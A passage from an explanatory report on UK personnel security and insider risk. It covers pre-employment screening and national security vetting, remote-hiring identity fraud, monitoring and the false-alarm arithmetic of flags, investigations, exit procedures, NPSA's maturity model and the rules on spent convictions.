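All these employers must also check an applicant's right to work. NPSA's minimum level is noticeably weaker than BPSS because it includes no employment history check and accepts the applicant's word about convictions, so an applicant can hide them by lying. A basic criminal record check now takes less than a day on average, so leaving it out saves little time.

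BS 7858 has a different weakness. It allows an employer to finish screening up to 12 weeks after the person starts work, or 16 weeks if the checks cover more than five years. A new system administrator could copy a lot of data in 12 weeks. NPSA prefers employers to finish screening before the start date. If the business cannot wait, NPSA suggests confirming the person's identity and right to work first, then giving them only temporary, managed access.

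### National security vetting

HM Government's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) treats vetting as an addition to the minimum recruitment checks. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) describes five levels of clearance, according to the Information Commissioner's Office decision *IC-329729-Z9S9*. Three are especially common. The Counter Terrorist Check is for people whose work brings them close to likely terrorist targets. Security Check clearance, the most widely held, covers SECRET material. Developed Vetting is for people who use a lot of TOP SECRET material. It is also for those who work alongside them, as a former civil servant explains in RUSI's *What is developed vetting?* (2026).

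The department or organisation responsible for a post decides which level it needs, and only a sponsor can request the clearance.

The government does not publish current waiting times for vetting. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) is the best public record of past delays. UKSV then aimed to complete 85% of Counter Terrorist Checks and Security Checks within 25 days, and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. In November 2022 it completed 36% and 54% respectively within those times. The Cabinet Office later abandoned a large programme to reform vetting. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* reports that the departments using UKSV lacked the money for it and preferred smaller improvements.

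In November 2025, an MP asked for average vetting times. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that UKSV was meeting its targets, but he gave no averages. He added that the government regularly reviews the targets (*Vetting*, 2025, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records). They may therefore no longer be 25 and 95 days, so a supplier planning a start date has to ask its sponsor.

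Vetting can also identify a concern without preventing the appointment. Peter Mandelson became British ambassador to Washington in 2025. In April 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told MPs that the vetting had led to a recommendation to deny Mandelson clearance, and that Foreign Office officials had not passed this on, as Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026) records. The Foreign Office did not have to follow such recommendations. Starmer had already ordered a review of the vetting because he thought it had failed, although it had raised the objection.

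Private employers can make the same mistake, for example when a screening company reports a false qualification to a recruiter who is desperate to fill the post and tells nobody. NPSA advises employers to put one senior person in charge of the process and to agree in advance how to handle adverse findings. The employer remains responsible for the final decision even if another company does the checks.

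### What screening can and cannot catch

Most of the insiders in the 2013 study had no malicious intent when they joined, so screening could at best have revealed earlier misconduct. The civil service checks for one kind, internal fraud. Participating departments record staff they dismissed for fraud, or would have dismissed if they had not resigned, and bar them from working in participating departments for five years. Without that record, someone could resign during an investigation, get a reference giving only employment dates and join another department.

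Even thorough checks miss people with nothing on record. Daniel Houghton must have passed close vetting to join MI6, and a criminal record check would probably not have kept David Smith out of the Berlin embassy.

A trained infiltrator is hard to screen out for another reason. A foreign state can choose a recruit with a real name, a real degree and no convictions, who will pass every check. Screening works better against people who have to lie to get the job, such as an impostor or a dismissed fraudster. It may also deter some people from applying, although nobody can count them.

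Because of these limits, the employer still has to restrict access. It should also repeat relevant checks when someone changes jobs. A payroll clerk who moves into system administration can do far more damage than before, and the checks for the first job may have been too light for the second.

### False identities and remote hiring

In 2013, infiltrating a company usually meant turning up in person. Remote work has made it much easier. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, had been sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. The workers used stolen American identities, and Chapman kept many of the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States.

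A stolen identity defeats several checks at once. The database search finds a real person with a long history, the criminal record check covers that person's convictions, not the applicant's, and the degree may be genuine. An accomplice can answer the reference request, and the person on the video call may not be the one who does the work. These hires are seeded insiders because they join under false pretences, although many seem to want a salary more than the employer's secrets. The low share of infiltrators in the 2013 study is therefore a poor guide to the risk of infiltration in remote jobs today.

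UK employers already have advice that would stop some of these frauds. The UK Government requires organisations that check identity digitally to compare the photograph and personal details with the person who turns up for work. NHS Employers requires a meeting in person. The SIA, which regulates the private security industry, tells companies to verify who sent an electronic reference and record how they did it.

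Identity documents are harder to check when a remote employee may never appear in person. NPSA's *Employment Screening Quick Guide* (2023) still carried advice from the COVID-19 pandemic, which allowed employers to accept scanned documents by email as long as they arranged to see the originals as soon as possible. An employer that accepted the scans but never checked the originals made it easier for an impostor to get hired. NPSA's main screening page, updated in November 2025, contains no specific advice on faked video interviews or on laptops sent to an accomplice's address.

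A sensible rule for a high-risk remote role would be for the employer to meet the person once before granting any important access, and to use the meeting to examine their original documents, ask about their history and hand over the laptop. If travel is impossible, a trusted third party near the applicant could do this. The employer would then need to confirm from time to time that the same person is still doing the work. NPSA already advises a similar check on a contractor's first day, when the employer can compare the new arrival with a photograph of the person who passed the checks. A meeting would not expose a well-prepared spy with a genuine passport, but it would make it much harder for one fraudster to hold jobs at several companies under different names.

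## What happens between a person's first day and departure?

Pre-employment screening takes a few weeks, but an employee may stay for thirty years. NPSA's fullest advice on this period is *Ongoing Personnel Security*, a 2014 guide. NPSA has since updated parts of it with online modules, a 2023 guide to departures and joint guidance with the NCSC on data theft.

### Induction and access

New employees form their first impression of an employer's security at induction. NPSA advises employers to explain the rules and the reasons for them at induction, and to plan security messages for the first 12 months. In its 2014 guide, NPSA adds that staff often comply more readily when training also helps them at home, for example with safe online banking. Contractors should get an induction too, though it can be less thorough.

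The new employee then needs access to the rooms, files and systems the job requires, but no others. NPSA recommends standard permissions for each role, which make it easy for a manager to see when one of six payroll clerks has a permission the other five lack. Everyone also needs their own login.

Some of the older technical advice needs checking. The 2014 guide recommends prompting staff to change passwords regularly. Ten years later, the joint guidance with the NCSC cited arbitrary demands for complex passwords as an example of security policies that hinder people's work.

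### What line managers can notice

Line managers are usually best placed to see that someone is struggling or has stopped following the rules. NPSA wants their job descriptions to include security, and wants employers to discipline managers who neglect it. But NPSA acknowledges that managers may notice a problem and still do nothing, because dealing with it takes time or they feel unsupported. Training them to spot warning signs will not solve either problem.

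NPSA's online modules list possible signs of concern, including personality traits such as self-importance, arrogance and restlessness, and workplace behaviours such as unauthorised handling of sensitive material. The behaviours are much more useful. A manager can establish whether someone took a file home, but may think an employee arrogant simply because they don't get on. NPSA's 2014 guide requires evidence observed at work and recommends objective checks to protect staff from a manager with a grudge. Managers may ask about an employee's private life if work is suffering, but should concentrate on conduct and performance.

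One of NPSA's cases involves a man in the defence industry who said he had suffered two homophobic assaults and accused the police of failing to investigate them. He started carrying weapons and later, while still working in the defence sector, received a suspended sentence for having a hammer and a machete in public. Some months after leaving his job, he emailed classified military information to people with no authority to see it. NPSA suggests that early intervention by managers might have changed his mind. That is possible, but his grievance was against the authorities, and a manager could do little about that. A court sentence is a much clearer warning than a personality trait, provided the employer hears of it.

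Managers have fewer chances to notice problems among remote staff. NPSA advises managers to agree how often they will meet remote workers, and to arrange local management for those who work far away.

### Appraisal and welfare

Employers can add security questions to the yearly appraisal. For sensitive roles, NPSA suggests a form about changes in personal and financial circumstances. If the organisation is a likely target for overseas interests, the form can also ask about contacts with foreign nationals. Other staff can go through a short checklist with their manager. The checklist also protects them by showing which questions are appropriate. The government uses a similar system for vetted staff. The Cabinet Office's *Maintaining Security Clearances* (2015) requires people with Developed Vetting to complete an annual form, and asks all cleared staff to report changes such as a divorce or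 a new person living with them.

A declaration form is more likely to help an honest employee with debts than to expose a spy, who is unlikely to declare secret payments. It gives the employee a routine opportunity to mention the debts before anyone exploits them. But NPSA also tells employers to combine what human resources knows about welfare with computer and security records when they assess the risk someone poses. If staff learn that asking for help with debt raises their risk rating, fewer will ask. An employer can reduce this problem by keeping its counselling service separate from security and telling staff when a counsellor would have to pass information on.

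### Reporting by colleagues

Colleagues often notice unusual behaviour and say nothing, according to NPSA's *Monitoring and assessment*. NPSA's "It's OK to Say" programme encourages them to speak up. In some cases in the 2013 study, one department knew about worrying behaviour but did not tell the others.

The line manager is usually the first person to tell about a concern over a colleague. Where that isn't enough, NPSA suggests a hotline, which should be open day and night because people may not want to call while they are at work with that colleague. If the employer runs the hotline itself, the staff who answer it should be independent of those who investigate. Callers can be anonymous, but an employer should promise to protect their identity only as far as possible, because an investigation may have to reveal it. NPSA also wants sanctions for malicious reports.

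In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tested how often employees report a suspicious approach. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes how they posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. They based the three messages on real ones, and each went further than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported them. The test covered only one company, and some people may simply have ignored an unwanted message. People probably also find it easier to report a stranger than a friend at work, so the rate for colleagues could be even lower.

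Whether a 39% reporting rate is good enough depends on how many people the recruiter approaches. If five employees each have a 39% chance of reporting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. The employer would probably hear about a broad campaign. A recruiter who approached only one person would go unreported 61% of the time, and more often if they chose someone less likely to report.

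Training may help employees recognise and report people who use conversation to extract sensitive information. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff (2024) tested such training in a 12-month randomised experiment at a large corporation and found an improvement.

### Repeat checks and changes of role

Government departments look into concerns about cleared staff between routine reviews. *Aftercare and existing clearances*, a page of official guidance, calls this "aftercare". NPSA tells other employers that they may need to repeat checks when someone passes probation, gets promoted or moves to a riskier role. To show that background checks are not enough, it quotes a US defence official who said that every spy caught had passed them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who fail the checks do not normally get access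 to secrets.

When people change roles, they often keep access they no longer need. A clerk who moves from payments to purchasing could create a false supplier in the new job and pay it using permissions from the old one. NPSA advises employers to remove the old access and, where appropriate, to set permissions to expire at the end of a posting. Anyone who wants an extension should have to apply as they did the first time. The Ministry of Justice's *End or change of employment* makes managers responsible for removing access when someone changes roles or leaves.

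### How data leaves an organisation

The joint guidance from the NCSC and NPSA lists the main routes by which data leaves: email, webmail, external storage such as USB sticks, messaging apps, online meetings, social media, wireless connections and devices with accounts for more than one organisation. People also photograph screens, take paper documents or tell someone what they know. Some disguise the data first. The guidance recommends prioritising email and external storage, because its case studies suggest this would reduce the risk significantly.

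It divides the technical measures into three kinds:

| Kind of measure | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stops the transfer | Limiting who can open a file, or blocking unapproved storage devices |
| Monitor | Draws attention to the transfer as it happens or soon afterwards | Warning the sender that an address is outside the organisation, or holding an email until someone has reviewed it |
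| Audit | Lets an investigator reconstruct events later | Keeping activity logs that staff cannot alter |

For each route, the employer asks whether it can block the route without disrupting legitimate work. If it can, it asks what workaround staff might use and assesses that in the same way. This step is particularly useful because a ban on USB sticks achieves little if staff switch to private webmail. If the employer cannot block a route, it monitors it, and if it cannot monitor it, it keeps records for a later audit. If it cannot keep records either, someone has to explain the remaining risk to the person responsible for it.

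In 2014 a disgruntled internal auditor at a British supermarket leaked the details of nearly 100,000 employees, which cost the company more than £2 million. He had legitimate access to the data and took it on a USB stick. According to the NCSC guidance, there were no controls on copying or exporting it. NPSA uses the case to show what can happen when an employer fails to monitor staff. Monitoring might have revealed the copying, but a block on unapproved devices would have stopped him from using the USB stick.

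Limiting access also makes investigations easier. When someone leaked a draft policy from a UK government department, almost certainly through WhatsApp, up to 180 people had been able to see the draft within a very short time, and the leaker has not been identified.

Detection software has limits too. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports a trial with 150 employees in which two common approaches did not help to detect insider risk: anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity, and data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data leaving the network. The NCSC guidance suggests using data loss prevention software, which may still be worth having because it could stop careless transfers even if it is poor at identifying people with bad intentions. NPSA also warns that logs may go unread, because there is rarely enough staff time to review them.

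### What to do with a flag

Suppose that a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are planning harm. Its monitoring system flags 90% of people who are planning harm, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the results would be:

| | Planning harm | Not planning harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 99.9 | 101.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 1,898.1 | 1,898.3 |
| Total | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |

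The system flags about 102 people, of whom about two are real threats. A flagged person therefore has about a 1 in 57 (1.8%) chance of being a threat, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an employee picked at random.

If *p* is the share of staff planning harm, *d* the share of them the system detects and *f* the share of other staff it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is a threat is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is so small, reducing false alarms raises this chance far more than improving detection does. Detecting everyone who is planning harm would raise it from 1.8% to only 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%.

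These figures are for a single run. If the system ran every month and its errors were random each time, it would wrongly flag about 46% of innocent staff at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as night workers and system administrators, whose normal work looks unusual.

A flag this unreliable justifies a quick look at what happened, but not an accusation. NPSA wants someone who understands normal access to review each alert by hand. The reviewer should first check whether the employee was responsible, because an automated process or a colleague using the employee's password may have triggered the alert, and then whether the employee's job explains the activity. For example, an accountant who downloads 5,000 records at the end of the financial year is probably preparing the accounts.

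If doubt remains, the reviewer can talk to the employee. The NCSC guidance recommends telling them what activity the system detected and why it is unsafe, then asking what problem they are trying to solve. This is a sensible way to start when about 100 of the 102 people flagged are not planning any harm.

A second source of evidence can help a lot. If an independent check had the same error rates, both checks would flag about five innocent people and 1.6 real threats, so someone flagged twice would have roughly a one in four chance of being a threat. But requiring both flags would reduce the detection rate from 90% to 81%. Independence is also hard to achieve. An employee working late to meet a deadline may trigger alerts from both the door system and the computer system. A manager who already knows about the first flag may also judge the employee's behaviour more harshly.

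During a review, delaying the transfer is usually better than suspending the employee. Holding an email for an hour does little harm if the sender is innocent, but a suspension could damage their reputation. A reviewer who clears the employee should record the decision, or the next reviewer may count the old flag as evidence.

### Does monitoring cause the problems it looks for?

Critics of heavy monitoring argue that it breeds the resentment it is meant to detect. In two studies by Chase Thiel, of the University of Wyoming, and his colleagues, monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for example by cheating on a test, stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly, according to downes.ca's summary, *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. The researchers found that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and did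 not attribute the rule-breaking to resentment. A sense of fairness can reduce the effect, according to Tech Newsday's *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (2022). Most of this misconduct is far less serious than selling secrets, so the findings may not apply to spies.

Other research on monitoring is mixed. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* cites evidence that noticeable monitoring lowers employees' trust in their organisation, but also describes monitoring as an accepted way to get people to follow rules. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, list stress and lower job satisfaction among the possible harms, and higher productivity and safety among the benefits. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees'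 Job Performance*, found that monitoring improved performance among 223 employees in China, although people can work harder while trusting their employer less.

An NPSA module tells employers to emphasise that monitoring is meant to protect staff, not to spy on them. The same module suggests analysing an employee's emails after an interview to gauge their reaction, which many employees would call spying. The NCSC guidance is also inconsistent, because it advises against covert or individually targeted monitoring but recommends focusing on "users of concern". An employer can resolve this by separating routine monitoring, which depends on the role and everyone knows about, from the monitoring of a named suspect, which should require legal advice and a senior manager's approval.

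Early support is also a security measure, because it may remove a motive before there is anything to detect. NPSA quotes the 2013 study's finding that many insiders were disaffected, with disaffection ranging from the main reason for the act to a simple lack of commitment to their employer. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many acts better support would have prevented. But the false-alarm figures strengthen Paul Martin's argument for offering help before considering punishment, because nearly everyone the system flags is innocent.

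### Investigation and discipline

If a concern remains after the first review, the employer may need to investigate. NPSA's *Investigation & Disciplinary* warns that overreacting can lead to employment tribunals and a disaffected workforce, while failing to act can encourage staff to disregard the rules.

An experienced investigator with no connection to the case should be in charge. NPSA advises the investigator to consider whether the report could be malicious, whether there is an innocent explanation and whether the activity broke the rules. If the investigation goes ahead, the investigator agrees its scope with a lawyer, tells only those who need to know and records the reason for each step. The employer may suspend the employee, move them or restrict their access if they might tamper with evidence.

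An early interview can quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but in a serious case it may alert the suspect. NPSA therefore suggests that any extra monitoring should probably start before the interview, which also lets analysts learn what is normal for that person. The interviewer should gather information without being hostile, and the employee may bring a union representative or a colleague. Any search of a desk or locker needs an independent witness.

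The investigator's report then goes to a disciplinary hearing. NPSA's *Security Investigations Quick Guide* (2023) says the hearing decides on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether the misconduct more likely than not happened. This standard is lower than a criminal court's, but a flag with a 1.8% chance of being right falls far below it. If the allegation is unproven, the employer should take no further action against the employee. If a crime may have occurred, the employer should contact the police early, though it can continue its own process alongside theirs.

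After an investigation, NPSA wants the employer to fix the weaknesses found. For example, dismissing an employee who copied a database does little to protect the data if many other people can still copy it.

### Leaving

NPSA's *Exit procedures guidance* (2023) sets out a process that begins as soon as a manager learns that someone is leaving. The manager considers why they are leaving, where they are going and what they have access to. The employer can then keep the person's access unchanged during the notice period, reduce it or ask them to leave immediately. An employee who leaves on good terms may still need to lose access to commercial secrets if they are joining a competitor. But NPSA warns that unnecessary restrictions can cause ill-feeling.

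People who plan to take data may copy it before they resign, because they expect closer monitoring afterwards. NPSA therefore recommends reviewing a high-risk leaver's activity during the 30 days before the employer learned of the departure. For someone with three months' notice, this means keeping logs for at least four months. Someone could start copying earlier, but NPSA considers 30 days a reasonable compromise, given the work involved. One organisation in the NCSC case studies gives leavers an approved way to take personal information with them. This should reduce false alarms, because copying family photographs from a work laptop can look like theft.

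The exit interview usually takes place in the final week, or earlier if the risk is high. Employees may speak more frankly if their line manager is absent. The interviewer asks them why they are leaving and what they think of the organisation's security. The interviewer also collects the passwords for their files and reminds them of their continuing duties.

The employer must also recover passes, keys, devices and documents, and close the leaver's accounts. NPSA recommends a checklist, and advises asking the leaver's previous departments whether they recovered their equipment. The employer also needs to change door codes and shared passwords, because closing the leaver's accounts does not affect them. In 2013 a company at a US airport lost its contract after it failed to collect or deactivate the passes of more than 20 former employees. One of these former employees got into restricted areas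 at least twice with a colleague's help, according to NPSA.

Duties of confidentiality continue after a person leaves, as do obligations under the Official Secrets Act where it applies. Some employers ask leavers to sign a summary of these duties, but the duties can be difficult to enforce. The NCSC guidance describes a head of sales who downloaded sales contacts and sensitive intellectual property to a USB device, then joined a competitor despite restrictions in their contract. It was unclear whether the restrictions were enforceable and whether the employer was willing to go to court. The employer instead obtained a legally binding commitment that the former employee had deleted the data, and warned the competitor not to use it, but could not confirm through either step that no copies remained.

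## How is a personnel security programme run and measured?

Different departments usually run screening, appraisals, monitoring and exit procedures, so someone has to combine them into one programme. NPSA's Insider Risk Mitigation Framework is a plan for doing this, and its Personnel Security Maturity Model is a scale for judging the result. Both can help employers find what is missing from their programme, but there is much less evidence that employers who follow them suffer fewer insider events.

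### The Insider Risk Mitigation Framework

NPSA arranges the framework in three layers:

- The foundation consists of board engagement, a group of practitioners and stakeholders from across the business, and the role-based risk assessment.
- The mitigations are policies and procedures, screening and vetting, physical and technical measures, security education, monitoring and review, and investigation and discipline.
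- The concurrent actions are communications, security culture and continuous improvement.

The foundation comes before the mitigations because an employer cannot judge whether a measure is proportionate until it knows what the measure protects. The concurrent actions run throughout. Communications, for example, come too late if a company explains its email monitoring only after staff have discovered it.

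Under CPNI's *Board Engagement & Governance*, one board member has overall responsibility for protective security. A non-executive director, who sits on the board but does not help run the company, acts as an independent champion for the insider threat programme. Below the board, a director puts the strategy into practice with help from a working group. NPSA's *Insider Risk Practitioners & Stakeholders* lists 15 areas that might send a representative, including IT, human resources, procurement, counter-fraud, legal and the trade union. In a company of forty people, three or four would have to cover all 15 areas.

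The board comes first because a programme needs money and authority. Suppose a security manager finds that researchers keep their old access when they change teams. To fix this, human resources must report each move promptly, IT must spend time removing permissions, and the head of research must accept some delays. The security manager cannot order them to do this, but a board member can. NPSA therefore wants the owner of the risk to be someone who can influence resources, whatever their job title. It suggests questions for that person, such as whether they receive enough information about threats and whether the organisation has reviewed its insider risks in the past 12 months.

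According to NPSA's *Leadership and Governance*, research indicates that a single board-level owner is likely to make an organisation's approach to security more compliant and consistent. This claim does not cover how often insiders cause harm. A single owner can also be a weakness if the suspect is that owner or a close colleague. Staff can then approach the non-executive champion instead.

Many programmes probably start below board level. In October 2025 NPSA released *Insider Risk: A Guide to Influencing Leaders* for security professionals who are setting up a programme and want their senior leaders' support. There would be little need for such a guide if boards usually started programmes themselves.

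### Seven elements and six levels

With NPSA's *Personnel Security Maturity Model*, an adviser rates an organisation on seven elements: governance, the assessment of insider risk, pre-employment screening, the management of staff after they join, monitoring, the handling of investigations and discipline, and security culture. The levels run from 0 ("Innocent") to 5 ("Excellent"). The adviser relies mainly on a questionnaire that the organisation fills in, which asks for four kinds of evidence. The examples here concern governance:

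- Existence: who is responsible for managing the risk from people?
- Implementation: is personnel security a standing item at board meetings?
- Consistency: how do the policies fit into the wider business?
- Effectiveness: how does the organisation review its policies, for example after an incident?

The level descriptions in NPSA's booklet show what has to change between levels, but the booklet has no scoring rule, so an employer cannot work out exactly how much evidence it would need to reach the next one. The descriptions cover whole organisations, so the last column of this table is an illustration of how one element, pre-employment screening, might develop.

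| Level | The organisation, in NPSA's description | What its screening might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Innocent | Has no formal policies, training or procedures | Managers hire people on the strength of an interview |
| 1, Aware | Does what employment law requires, without a standard process | The company checks the right to work, but each manager decides whether to take up references |
| 2, Developing | Uses standard templates and counts breaches | Human resources follows one checklist and counts the employees who turn out to have lied |
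| 3, Competent | Has a consistent approach throughout, and recognises that management decisions can cause problems | Contractors get the same checks as employees in similar roles, and if someone starts work unchecked, the company asks who set the deadline |
| 4, Effective | Tracks early signs of trouble as well as breaches | The company tracks how many people receive access before their checks finish, and acts if the number rises |
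| 5, Excellent | Has a responsible board member, reviews its risks at least yearly and looks for better methods | The board member sees these figures, and the company tests its screeners with an invented application containing a false reference |

To move from level 2 to level 3 on screening, the company might show the adviser a written policy, a sample of completed files, equivalent files for contractors at every site, and a change it made after a check failed. It would also need to show that its screeners are competent and that it keeps a central record of their decisions, because NPSA's questions cover both.

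The organisation chooses a target level with its adviser, although a regulator or the responsible government department may set one. The target need not be level 5, and a company with little worth stealing could sensibly stop at level 3.

The levels do not match the framework perfectly. A responsible board member comes first in the framework, but the level descriptions include this role only at level 1, where organisations lack one, and at level 5, where they have one. An employer that followed the framework in order would therefore meet part of the level 5 description almost at once.

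NPSA also rates the risk at each level, from "very high" at level 0 to "low" at level 5. This is misleading, because risk also depends on who wants to attack the organisation and what it could lose. A weapons laboratory at level 5 may face more risk than a garden centre at level 0. In an annex about whole sectors, NPSA uses the same levels to rate vulnerability, which is a better term.

Any business can now use a free online version of the assessment. City Security Magazine's *Strengthen your organisation's personnel security with the NPSA maturity assessment tool* explains that one well-informed person answers five questions on each element, which takes about half an hour. The tool then rates each element, gives an overall rating and recommends improvements. The person answering may have designed the programme and may not know that a warehouse manager lets agency workers start without checks,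 so it would be sensible for someone from another department to complete the assessment separately and compare the answers. Employers should also look at the separate ratings before the overall one. A company that does no screening could score 0 on that element and 4 on the other six, and still average a respectable 3.4.

Defence contractors may go through a different assessment, under the UK government's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021). It covers companies that handle material at SECRET or above, and examines whether they look after cleared staff well enough to sponsor vetting. It does not rate their personnel security as a whole, so passing it does not replace a maturity assessment.

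### Costing a loss and rehearsing a crisis

A security manager who wants money from the board needs an estimate of what the company could lose. NPSA's *Asset Cost Estimation Tool (ACET)* requires only the company's annual turnover, number of full-time employees and sector. It produces an estimated loss for each critical asset, a reasonable worst case and, where public data allow, a comparison with similar organisations. These inputs probably suit an established manufacturer better than a young drug company whose single formula may be worth many times its turnover.

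The estimate covers the cost of a loss but not its likelihood, and a business case needs both. If losing an asset would cost £2 million and there is a 1% chance of losing it each year, the expected loss is £20,000 a year. On those figures, a measure costing £50,000 a year would not pay for itself even if it removed the risk completely.

In NPSA's *Insider crisis simulations*, managers play the leaders of an organisation as an insider event unfolds. They can run a free exercise themselves, pay to join one with people from other organisations, or pay for a half-day workshop about their own company. The scenarios cover unauthorised disclosure, sabotage and violence, though the free exercises launched in August 2024 included only the first two. NPSA's *Insider Risk Simulation exercise* (2024) reports testing with more than 125 organisations before the launch.

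In the evaluation for 2023–24, 82% of participants reported a better understanding of insider risk, and 74% were confident they knew how to reduce it. NPSA does not say how many people answered, and confidence is a poor measure of skill. A better test would give participants an unfamiliar scenario six months later and compare their decisions with those of managers who had never taken part. The exercises focus on communication during a crisis, so they are more likely to limit the damage from an insider event than to prevent one.

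### Custom or evidence?

Paul Martin, who used to run the organisation that is now NPSA, argues in CREST's recorded discussion *In Pursuit of Insider Risk* that personnel security still rests largely on custom, practice and supposition. One of his examples is the list of signs that managers use to try to spot an insider. He says some evidence exists, but much of it is of low quality and there are huge gaps. Kennedy cites a similar criticism from Stewart and Hobbs, who consider existing methods for managing insider risk limited and lacking in transparency.

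NPSA, however, says its maturity model is the product of "comprehensive and robust research into insider acts". Even if that is right, it does not answer Martin, because research into insider acts alone cannot show which measures prevent them.

Martin also suspects that an employer with no major incidents on record is probably failing to detect them. That goes too far for a small firm, where ten years without a serious insider event may be normal. But the firm cannot tell from its record alone whether it had no incidents or missed them.

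Rosalind Searle, an organisational psychologist at the University of Glasgow who spoke alongside Martin, said her team's research in Britain and Italy had linked codes of conduct to more moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that bad behaviour is harmless. Informal ways of reporting concerns seemed to do more good. The codes may not cause the disengagement, since organisations with a history of misconduct have more reason to write them. Still, the finding is a reason not to give much credit for merely having a policy, which is the first kind of evidence in the maturity model.

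Expert opinion cannot fill the gap in evidence. In *Mitigating Insider Threats*, Alghamdi, Niazi and colleagues asked 76 security practitioners how effective they thought various practices were. Practitioners know which measures are workable, but if Martin is right, many of their beliefs come from the same customs that need testing.

### What practitioners told Kennedy

Kennedy, a researcher at the University of Portsmouth, interviewed 14 personnel security practitioners for his 2025 study. They had 5 to 45 years' experience in the public and private sectors. He found them by snowball sampling, in which participants lead the researcher to others, and sorted their answers into themes.

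All 14 thought that organisations generally manage insider risk badly and that employers fail to assess it. One said that organisations believe pre-employment screening covers the risk. Another described employers that have separate programmes for fraud, corruption and professional standards, which nobody coordinates or links to security.

Eleven complained that other departments do not work well with security. Human resources often sees the first signs of trouble, for example in a disciplinary case, but treats the information as confidential. Security departments can be just as secretive. Auditors know which controls have failed but don't think of this as information about insider risk. Twelve of the 14 favoured "security convergence", managing physical, cyber, technical and personnel security together. One of the two doubters thought this would only create a bigger silo. That concern is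 fair, because a merged security department would still have to persuade human resources to cooperate.

Everyone Kennedy interviewed also found it hard to engage the rest of the organisation. Staff may think that someone is trying to catch them out, and employers worry about appearing to spy on them. Five participants blamed the language that security people use. Kennedy recommends replacing "insider risk" and "insider threat" with terms about employees' vulnerability and wellbeing. This might make the first conversation easier, but it could backfire if staff discovered that the wellbeing programme also involved monitoring their computer logs.

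The study is better evidence of how programmes go wrong than of how many do. Participants recruited through one another may share the same views, and people who work in personnel security have an interest in employers taking it more seriously. They also criticised human resources departments that had no chance to reply. Even if Kennedy had chosen 14 practitioners at random and they had all agreed, nearly a quarter of the profession could plausibly have disagreed. However, interviews suit a small sample better than a survey such as PwC's in 2026 does, because a practitioner can explain why two departments stopped talking to each other.

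### Would a higher score mean fewer events?

A maturity score measures whether an employer has policies, applies them consistently and reviews them. It does not measure how many insider events occur, and the employer's own incident count is not a reliable guide to that either, because a better programme also detects more incidents.

Suppose a company has 20 insider events a year and detects a quarter of them, so it records five. After it improves its programme, the true number falls to 15, but it now detects 60% of them and records nine. Recorded events have risen by 80% although actual events have fallen by 25%, and a board that looked only at recorded events might cancel a successful programme.

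CPNI's *Continuous Improvement* recommends several ways to measure effectiveness, including checking the risk register, defining metrics, using the maturity model and surveying security culture. An employer could do all of this and still not know what would have happened without a programme. Comparing employers with high and low maturity scores would not show whether programmes work either. Employers facing the most determined spies probably invest the most, so they could have high scores and many insider events even if their programmes work.

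A randomised trial would deal with this problem. NPSA could offer an adviser's help to a group of companies, choose at random which receive it this year, and help the others later. The trial would have to randomise whole companies or sites, because a new board owner or reporting line affects everyone who works there.

Serious deliberate events are too rare to be the main outcome. If *p*₁ is the share of companies that have one without the programme and *p*₂ the share with it, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly:

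7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 2% of companies had a serious event each year and a personnel security programme halved that to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to detect events equally well in both groups.

Common weaknesses are much easier to study. Suppose 30% of leavers still have a working account a week after they go, and the programme reduces this to 20%. The same formula gives about 290 leavers in each group, but the trial would need more because leavers from the same company are likely to have similar results. A few dozen companies in each group would probably be enough. Researchers could also send staff a fake recruiter's message, or have a stranger walk in without a pass, and count how many people report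 it. Caputo and colleagues' year-long experiment on training staff to recognise malicious questioning shows that a large employer will sometimes agree to a randomised trial.

Not every measure needs a trial: closing a leaver's account plainly stops the leaver from using it. Trials matter more for measures that depend on how people react, such as training managers to look for warning signs, because these could have no effect or even create the resentment they are meant to prevent.

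## What does UK law let an employer check, monitor and punish?

An employer can follow NPSA's advice and still break the law. Rejecting an applicant because of their nationality may be race discrimination, reading a suspect's emails may breach data protection law, and dismissing someone who leaked documents may be automatically unfair. The law also helps employers, because many deliberate insider acts are crimes. (Northern Ireland has its own employment and equality legislation, and Scotland has its own rules on criminal records.)

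### Old convictions

The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 sets out when a conviction becomes spent, after which most employers may not ask about it. In England and Wales, an adult's prison sentence of up to one year becomes spent a year after it ends. For sentences of between one and four years the wait is four years, and for most longer ones it is seven. A payroll clerk whose five-year sentence for fraud ended in 2018 would have had a clean basic check since 2025, even though the fraud is relevant to the job. The employer could not lawfully reject the clerk because of the conviction, even if it learned of it from a colleague.

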